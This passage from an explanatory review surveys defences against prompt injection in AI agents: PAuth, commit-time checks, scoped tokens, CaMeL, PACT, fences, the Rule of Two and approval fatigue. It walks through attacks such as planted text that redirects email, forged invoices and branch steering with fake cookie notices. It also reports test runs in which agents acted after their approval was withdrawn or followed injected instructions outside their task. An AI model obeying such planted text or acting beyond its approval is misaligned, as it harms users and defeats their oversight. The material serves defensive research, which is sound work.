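2. At each bank, a language model translates the text into a short program in a restricted language. Ordinary software then extracts the calls that the bank should expect. Chase expects one transfer to the user's Citi account, for a quarter of the Citi balance, if that balance is above $1,000.
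3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi replies with $1,200 in a signed "envelope", which records both the figure and the query that produced it.
4. The agent asks Chase to transfer $300 and attaches the envelope. Chase checks Citi's signature, confirms that 1,200 is more than 1,000 and that a quarter of it is 300, and makes the transfer.

If planted text leads the agent to ask for $301 or name a different recipient, the request doesn't match and Chase asks the user about it. The agent can't forge the envelope because it doesn't have Citi's signing key. So PAuth can handle an amount that nobody knew when the user gave the instruction, which a rich authorisation request can't easily do.

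Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks and 634 unauthorised calls, which changed a payee or an amount, used an unrelated tool or skipped a condition. PAuth stopped every unauthorised call by referring it to the user. All 100 tasks ran without a question to the user when their wording included every necessary detail, but only 71 did with the original wording.

The other 29 tasks are the most relevant to an assistant that reads mail. In one, the user asked the agent to add a new colleague to "the necessary channels" and to find the details in somebody's message. The researchers rewrote the task to give her name, her address and the two channels. The original version required the agent to learn what to do from something it read, and so does "pay the invoices in my inbox." PAuth can't derive an account number from that request, so it has to ask for one.

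The agent can avoid the interruption by looking up the missing details first and showing the user a rewritten task with those details highlighted. An agent that has been hijacked, or misled by a forged invoice, might highlight the attacker's account number, which PAuth would then enforce precisely. The agent can't widen its own authority, but it can propose a wider task. Sharma and colleagues assume that users will review every task carefully before they submit it, which is a demanding assumption because people readily approve routine requests.

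PAuth breaks ScopeGate's rule because a language model helps write the permissions. Sharma and colleagues argue that this is safe because the model at each bank works only as a translator and can't read the web or other outside data. The exception seems reasonable, since the danger comes from a model that has read a stranger's text, and this one hasn't read the user's mail. But it does receive tool descriptions from all the connected servers, so a malicious server could try to plant an instruction in one.

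The translation could also be wrong. Two members of the team inspected the results for all 100 tasks and found no errors, and they argue that most mistakes would cause an unnecessary question rather than an unauthorised payment. The cost was at most four cents per task. Adoption is a bigger obstacle, because each service has to run PAuth and see the full text of the user's task, including the parts that concern other companies. An organisation could run a trusted proxy for services that haven't adopted it, but that proxy would hold the users' OAuth tokens, and the protection would be only as good as the proxy.

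### Permission that lapses before the action

An agent may act on an approval that is no longer valid. Suppose a manager approves a software release, then withdraws the approval while the agent is still preparing the files. The files haven't changed, so a check on them succeeds and the release goes ahead. This can happen without prompt injection, even when the agent works as its developer intended.

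*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about faults of this general kind in three agent products. The vendors have fixed all of these faults. In five cases, an approval survived a change that should have cancelled it. An OpenClaw user, for example, could approve a script that then ran with different contents. In the other 12, the approval had never covered what the product did. For example, Cursor, a coding tool, displayed a command for approval and ran it with arguments that the user couldn't see.

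Santos-Grueiro proposes commit-time authorisation, in which the service checks the authority for an action at the moment the action takes effect. The check requires five things:

- an approval that is still in force;
- the facts on which the approval depended, unchanged;
- the completion of any earlier steps it relied on;
- an exact match between the approved action and the requested one;
- a route to the action that nobody has cancelled.

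All five must belong to the same approval. Suppose a manager gives approval 3 for version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket moves to version 8, and the manager gives approval 4 for that version, then revokes it. Approval 3 is still in force, and version 8 is current. A program that checked separately for "a live approval" and "a current version" would accept the change, although no live approval covers version 8.

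The check and the action must also happen in a single step, because an approval could otherwise lapse between them. This is easier if one service controls both. If the approval system and the ticket system belong to different owners, the approval system can issue a reservation, which permits one exact action once, before a deadline. The ticket system uses up the reservation as it makes the change. A manager who withdraws the approval after the reservation is issued may not be able to stop the action, because the reservation stays valid until it expires. A short deadline reduces this risk but makes a slow agent more likely to have to start again.

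Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents notice a withdrawn approval without such a check. Five models received a system prompt instruction to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through each task, the approval or one of its conditions lapsed. Depending on the run, the agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for checking the current status. The table shows how often each model completed the task without authority when nothing outside the model prevented it.

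| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

The totals for Fable are lower because Anthropic's system refused some of the requests. An agent that received no signal couldn't see some of the changes, so the first column partly measures a lack of information. The last column is more informative because all the models could have checked the status before acting, but only GPT-5.6 Sol did so nearly every time. The three stronger models almost always stopped when they received a notice, which suggests that they were willing to follow the rule but didn't look for reasons to apply it.

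With the commit-time check in place, no unauthorised change took effect, but the design guaranteed this because the service and the experimenter applied the same rule. The check took less than a millisecond on average. Agents could also keep working after a refusal. In a set of coding tasks, the three stronger models had 12 releases refused or withheld after permission was withdrawn without notice. In 11 of these cases, the agent published to a test site it had separate permission to use, as its instructions allowed.

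The guarantee covers only facts that the service's owner has listed as relevant and only actions that pass through the check. The check can't take back information that an agent has already sent. The guarantee also depends on the original approval being sound. If a user approved a payment to the account number on a forged invoice, the payment will pass as long as neither the approval nor the invoice has changed since.

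## Does narrower authority contain a hijacked agent, and what gets through?

Narrower authority can't help much when the user has approved a forged invoice. It should help far more when planted text leads an agent to do something its task didn't require, such as deleting a file it was only supposed to read. The benefit is hard to measure because most tests report only a single rate of successful attacks. If an agent with a broad token deletes the file in one run and an agent with a narrow token doesn't in another, the narrow token may have blocked the deletion, or the model may not have attempted it.

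### One decision under four kinds of authority

Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, separates the model's decision from its effect with a method called paired replay.

1. The model receives a task, such as summarising report.txt, and asks to read the file.
2. The result contains planted text, such as an instruction to delete the file.
3. The model makes its next request. The test software records the action, the resource and the arguments.
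4. The software submits that same request under four kinds of authority, restoring the files and accounts to their earlier state each time.

All four conditions use the same model decision, so any difference in their results comes from the authorisation. The first uses a broad bearer token, which has a valid signature and expiry date but doesn't limit actions or resources. The second uses a scoped token that lists the actions and resources the task needs. The third adds DPoP, which ties the scoped token to its holder. The fourth sends each request to Open Policy Agent, a separate program that checks it against the same permissions.

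Hagverdiyev defines two events in terms of the model's request q, the task t, the set I of requests that the task permits, and the kind of authority p.

- C(q, t) = 1 if q is not in I, and 0 otherwise.
- H(q, p, t) = 1 if C(q, t) = 1 and the service carries out q under p, and 0 otherwise.

C means the model has departed from its task, and H means harm followed. A different token can change H but not C, because q stays the same.

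The main experiment used 128 scenarios, divided equally among files, calendars, mail and payments. The attacks aimed to destroy or disclose something, cause an outside effect such as sending a message, or gain more authority. Five small models running on a local computer faced each attack ten times. The table counts only validly formatted decisions the models made after seeing the planted text.

| Model | Valid decisions | Requests outside the task | Carried out under the broad token | Carried out under each scoped condition |
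|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1,280 | 636 | 454 (35.5%) | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,280 | 522 | 484 (37.8%) | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1,267 | 629 | 465 (36.7%) | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1,277 | 154 | 133 (10.4%) | 0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1,270 | 113 | 113 (8.9%) | 0 |

The models made 2,054 requests outside their tasks, and the service carried out 1,649 of them under the broad token. The other 405 failed for ordinary reasons. In one case, Llama 3.1 asked for a calendar called "project-1", which didn't exist. Counting these failures as successes for the narrow token would have exaggerated the token's benefit.

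DPoP and Open Policy Agent prevented nothing that the plain scoped token didn't. This is unsurprising, because DPoP protects against the use of stolen tokens and nobody in these runs had stolen one, while Open Policy Agent applied the same permissions as the token.

Under the scoped conditions, the service also refused none of the 2,463 requests that the models made within their tasks after reading planted text. After each refusal of a forbidden request, the model had one more chance to act. Qwen3 always chose a permitted action or used no tool, but Mistral did so only about 54% of the time. Hagverdiyev didn't check whether the user eventually got a correct answer.

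### What the zeros mean

A correct program should produce these zeros, because Hagverdiyev wrote each task's permissions in advance, the attacks called for actions outside them, and the service checked requested actions against those permissions. Hagverdiyev acknowledges this and presents the measurement method as the contribution.

The result is still useful, because the models departed from their tasks in about a third of their decisions and the scoped service blocked all of those requests, though it did not make the models resist injection. The experiment also does not show that software can work out the right permissions from a user's request, which is the goal of PAuth.

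Hagverdiyev also tried two much stronger models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.3. The models made 487 valid decisions after reading planted text, and none fell outside the task. The service had nothing to block, so these runs don't measure how well it would contain such models. The planted text was fairly crude, typically a "system instruction" that claimed to replace the user's request, so the models may not behave as well when faced with the subtler wording that Mellafe Zuvic and Hossen used.

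Hagverdiyev ran a smaller experiment with Llama 3.2 3B on three banking and three calendar tasks chosen from AgentDojo, a public benchmark that tests agents on simulated office tasks with and without attacks.

| Outcome | Broad token | Scoped token |
|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded | 11 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Agent completed the task despite an attack | 5 of 24 | 6 of 24 |
| Agent completed the task with no attack | 9 of 24 | 9 of 24 |

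The scoped token stopped the attacks without any visible loss of usefulness, but the model failed most tasks even when nobody attacked it, so there was little usefulness to lose. A third of all runs ended because the model produced a malformed request. In seven of the 24 attacked runs with the scoped token, the agent never reached the planted text.

### Harm within the task's permissions

During an early trial, one of Hagverdiyev's agents paid a legitimate bill twice. The scoped token allowed this because it specified the action and the payee but not the number of payments.

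An attacker can exploit the same kind of gap. Suppose a user asks the assistant to read three private contracts and email a summary to their accountant. The host program obtains a token that permits reading those three files and sending mail. The token expires after five minutes and works only for that program. The supplier who sent one of the contracts has planted text in it. The table shows what that text could make the assistant do with this token, and with a stricter one that allows mail only to the accountant.

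| What the planted text changes | Token for reading the files and sending mail | Token that also names the accountant |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes a contract | Blocked | Blocked |
| The summary goes to the supplier | Allowed | Blocked |
| The summary contains false bank details | Allowed | Allowed |
| The agent sends the summary 50 times | Allowed | Allowed |

The mail service accepts the message to the supplier because the token is valid and covers sending mail, and the service doesn't check who chose the recipient. Shortening the token's lifetime wouldn't help.

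Naming the accountant in the token removes one weakness if the user gave the address. But people make requests like "send it to the accountant listed in the contracts". The assistant then has to take the address from a file, and the supplier may have written that part of it.

*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a user asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to their boss. The task requires the page to influence the body of the message, but the page shouldn't influence the recipient. A rule that blocks any call affected by outside text would stop the agent from emailing the summary, while one that ignores outside influence would let text on the page change the recipient.

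### Planning before reading

CaMeL, a 2025 design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, divides the agent's work between two models. One model, the planner, receives the user's request but no files, emails or web pages, and writes a complete program for the task. The other, a quarantined model, reads the untrusted material but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks the values against security rules before each tool call.

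The contracts task would go roughly as follows.

1. The planner writes a program that reads the three files, asks the quarantined model to summarise them, and sends the result to the address the user gave.
2. The software reads the files and labels their contents with their origin.
3. The quarantined model reads the supplier's instruction to send the summary elsewhere. It may obey by putting the supplier's address in the summary, but it can't send anything or alter the program.
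4. The software sends the summary to the accountant, whose address carries a label showing that it came from the user.

If the user had instead asked the assistant to find the address in the contracts, the program would have the quarantined model extract it. The supplier's text could make that model return the supplier's address instead, and the program would still run as planned. Only the label would reveal the problem, and a rule that recipients must come from the user would stop the message or refer it to the user.

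*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls these two protections control-flow integrity and data-flow security. Control-flow integrity means that untrusted text can't change which actions the program contains or the conditions for running them, and the separation between the models provides it. Data-flow security means that untrusted text can't manipulate the values the program uses, which also requires the labels and rules.

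False bank details in the summary would still get through, because the summary is supposed to come from the contracts and so has the expected label.

Agents complete fewer ordinary tasks when CaMeL protects them. Fan and colleagues tested five models on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks with CaMeL, with their own system, PACT, and with no defence. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed in each case.

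| Model | No defence | CaMeL | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-turbo | 20.6% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Qwen-plus | 60.8% | 29.9% | 45.4% |
| Qwen-max | 46.4% | 29.9% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4% | 28.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8% | 30.9% | 46.4% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but lost between about a third and a half of the tasks the undefended agent completed. A competitor took these measurements with models that are not the latest, so CaMeL could lose fewer tasks with a better planner.

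The same runs can understate the danger. The undefended agents resisted all but one, two or three of the 27 attacks, depending on the model, so stopping three attacks doesn't seem worth losing half the completed tasks. But those attacks used the benchmark's standard wording, and Nasr and colleagues found that someone who keeps rewording an attack can succeed far more often. Rewording doesn't help against CaMeL's planner, which never reads the text.

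PACT is meant to recover some of the lost work by giving each argument of a tool call a role, such as "target" for a recipient or "content" for the body of a message. Outside text may supply content, but not targets, commands or passwords. PACT also tracks a value's origin through several tool calls, so an attacker can't disguise an address by having the agent save it in a file and read it back. When Fan and colleagues switched off this tracking in a controlled test, the share of attacks PACT stopped fell from 100% to 80%.

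Fan and colleagues argue that CaMeL rejects legitimate calls that mix trusted and untrusted values, because it checks each call as a whole. In their test, CaMeL's rule blocked six legitimate actions and PACT's blocked none. But they used a simplified version of CaMeL, so the test is better evidence against whole-call rules than against CaMeL itself.

The test also supplied PACT with the correct role and origin for every value. When software inferred them for 20 real tools, it got 87.1% of the roles and 77.4% of the origins right. A wrong label on an address can let an attack through even if PACT's rule is sound.

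Agents that operate a screen are harder to protect in this way, because the planner has no access to the screen and so can't locate the buttons. Foerster and colleagues had the planner prepare for many situations, such as a cookie notice covering the page. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five and four for CaMeL on AgentDojo. This design kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks.

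The attacker can no longer add actions to the plan but can influence which branch the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They put a fake cookie notice in an advertisement, so that an agent following its plan for dismissing cookie notices would click through to the attacker's site. A rule about recipients can't prevent this, because a click is only a pair of coordinates and its effect depends on what is on the screen. The researchers tested two ways of cross-checking what the agent sees, and designed attacks to bypass each one.

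### Losing authority by reading

David C reports a simpler rule that Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista reached in a public exchange. It reduces a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the content the model is reading. An assistant that opened a stranger's email could then do nothing in the user's mailbox, because the stranger has no privileges there.

This would stop the theft of the bank correspondence, but it would also stop the contracts task, because the assistant could no longer send mail to anyone, even the accountant, after reading the supplier's contract.

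*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves what a closely related rule, called a fence, achieves. As soon as the agent reads anything untrusted, the fence permanently withdraws every tool that planted text could use to leak data.

Dongol defines a leak by comparing the agent with an imaginary reference agent that has the same plan and checks, but whose model never follows planted text. The real agent is "relatively secure" if an attacker can learn nothing from it that they couldn't also learn from the reference agent. Suppose a user has told an assistant to send their calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. Planted text that makes the assistant send the calendar reveals nothing new, because an honest request would have produced the same reply. It would be a leak if the text made the assistant add a password reset code, since no request would get the code from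 the reference agent.

Dongol proves that with a fence, every plan is secure in this sense, whatever the attacker writes. The proof assumes that each injection produces a single tool call and that the user's secrets don't affect when the model obeys. It also assumes that the attacker sees the contents and order of the agent's messages but not their exact timing. The proof-checking program Isabelle/HOL verified the proof.

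Narrowing an agent's authority leaves no gap only if it happens before the agent first reads untrusted text, or at that moment. If the agent reads an untrusted email, then reads a secret, and only then gives up its sending tool, instructions planted in the email can make it send the secret first. Giving up the tool after reading the email but before reading the secret is better, but the agent may already have private data in memory from an earlier session, which it could send before it gives up the tool.

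The theorem covers only agents whose plan is complete before they read anything untrusted, which excludes agents like the invoice assistant, whose model chooses each call as it goes. It also concerns only leaks, so it doesn't apply to a planted instruction to delete a file. Dongol notes that an agent forbidden to do anything would be perfectly secure by this definition, so developers must test separately whether an agent can finish its work.

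### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers more choice about what to give up. It builds on Willison's "lethal trifecta" and lists three properties:

- **A:** the agent processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** the agent has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** the agent can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent may have no more than two of these in one session. If a task needs all three, the agent should work under supervision, such as human approval or another reliable check.

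An email assistant normally has all three. It could give up A by reading mail only from senders the user trusts, or B by working without the user's private mail, perhaps in a test account. It could restrict C by sending mail only to trusted recipients or only after a person has checked the draft. Restricting C is the most practical option for most people, although a trusted recipient can still receive a false summary. Meta states that the rule doesn't address misinformation in an agent's answers.

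Because the rule applies to a session, developers can also divide the work into stages. Meta describes an agent that first searches the web without access to private data, then makes a one-way switch, losing its means of outside communication before it opens internal systems. Planted text from the web may still influence the model, but the agent can't send anything out. A mailbox connection that lasts for months makes this division difficult because the assistant has all three properties from the start and keeps them.

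The rule is easy to remember and apply during design, but it is coarse. The contracts task and an attack on it both have all three properties. For such tasks, the rule relies on supervision instead.

### When people approve everything

How well a person's approval protects them depends partly on what it covers. In another of Dongol's examples, a user approves a reply, which lets the agent send one message. Planted text can make the agent use that approval to send private data first, and the user's own reply then fails. If the approval covers the exact text and recipient, the planted text can only make the agent send the message the user wanted. An attacker who can measure when messages arrive may still learn a little, because an injected call that matches the approved reply goes out a step early.

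A precise approval request still helps only if somebody reads it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying attention.

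Hyrax, a software site, reports a test that measured this more directly. Testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate didn't fall over time. Hyrax's account is second-hand, and the results support a change that Anthropic was making to its own product, so they need independent confirmation.

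Hyrax also reports that users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. The contrast with the 97% approval rate suggests that users read a plan more carefully than a command that follows dozens of others, although they may reject plans because they dislike the approach, not because they notice a danger.

In August 2026, Anthropic made the classifier, called auto mode, the default on several of its subscriptions. If the reported rates are right, the classifier does much better than tired users. But it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

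Approval can also come too late. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an agent that reads customer records and drafts a reply. A person who checks the reply can stop it from going out, but the agent has already read the records and may be able to disclose them another way. OpenAI therefore recommends limiting what the agent reads as well as what it sends.

Another way to make approval more effective is to ask for it less often. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a system that labels data with the people who may read it. In its example, Alex's inbox contains a preview of sales figures from Priya and a question from Marco, who isn't entitled to see the figures. An agent that has read both emails may share its draft only with people who could read both:

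{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The software therefore won't let the agent send the draft to Marco without Alex's approval. If Priya had copied Marco into her email, his name would be in both sets and the agent could reply without asking. Alex sees a request only when information is about to reach somebody new, and the request can show what the information is and who would receive it. If the labels on the contracts named the user and the accountant as readers, the agent could send the summary to the accountant without asking, but would need approval to send it to the supplier.

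### Does a contained agent remain useful?

In an August 2026 SC Media article, a Sophos writer objects that limiting agents can make them useless, because the abilities people want also make agents dangerous. People want agents to read their data, understand outside information and act on both. The writer says trials fail when companies constrain agents until they achieve nothing. OpenAI says controls that obstruct legitimate work can push employees towards tools that their company supervises less. If so, very strict limits on an agent could leave a company less secure than moderate ones.

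In defense of tighter limits, Microsoft argues that labels increase an agent's independence, because the usual alternative is asking a person about every important action. An agent working only on public code, or only on private code, could run without interruption. The software would step in only when private code was about to become public.

An agent can also remain useful without carrying out its own decisions. Help Net Security's *When your AI assistant has the keys to production* reports a survey's proposal for agents that maintain computer networks. The model would investigate a fault and draft a change, and a separate program that the model can't bypass would decide whether to apply it. Only the changes that could do the most damage would need a person's approval. OpenAI suggests starting with a clearly defined job and widening the agent's access as evidence grows that the limits work.

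These replies are convincing for repetitive work, but much weaker for a request like "deal with my inbox". That request lets other people's messages determine what the agent does, so any rule that stops strangers from influencing its actions will also prevent much of the work. The AgentDojo results also show that finer rules reduce the number of tasks lost to the defence, but not to zero. With GPT-4o-mini, PACT completed 50% more tasks than CaMeL, but about a fifth fewer than the agent with no defence.

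Few products had adopted these designs by late 2026. The Sophos writer found that no mainstream agent program used CaMeL or a similar division between two models. The programs covered included Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini CLI. The writer also found that nobody had built a version of CaMeL fit for everyday use. Sandboxes were much more common, though users often had to turn them on. A sandbox limits the damage an agent can do to the computer it runs on, but it doesn't prevent misuse of the accounts the agent needs for its work.

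Microsoft has gone furthest in releasing such tools, but they are experimental. *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that the company's Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers, could label data and check the labels before each tool call. The framework can also hide untrusted text from the main model and pass it to a quarantined one. GitHub Copilot CLI has similar experimental support, but users must switch it on, and it covers only some of the tools in GitHub's own server.

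In the Agent Framework's example, an attacker posts a bug report containing an instruction for the agent to publish a file of secrets. The agent may read the file, but the file is labelled "private", so the software blocks the agent from posting its contents in a public comment or requires a person's approval first. The protection depends on developers labelling their data sources. In the May release, the software treated data from any tool without a label as trusted and public.
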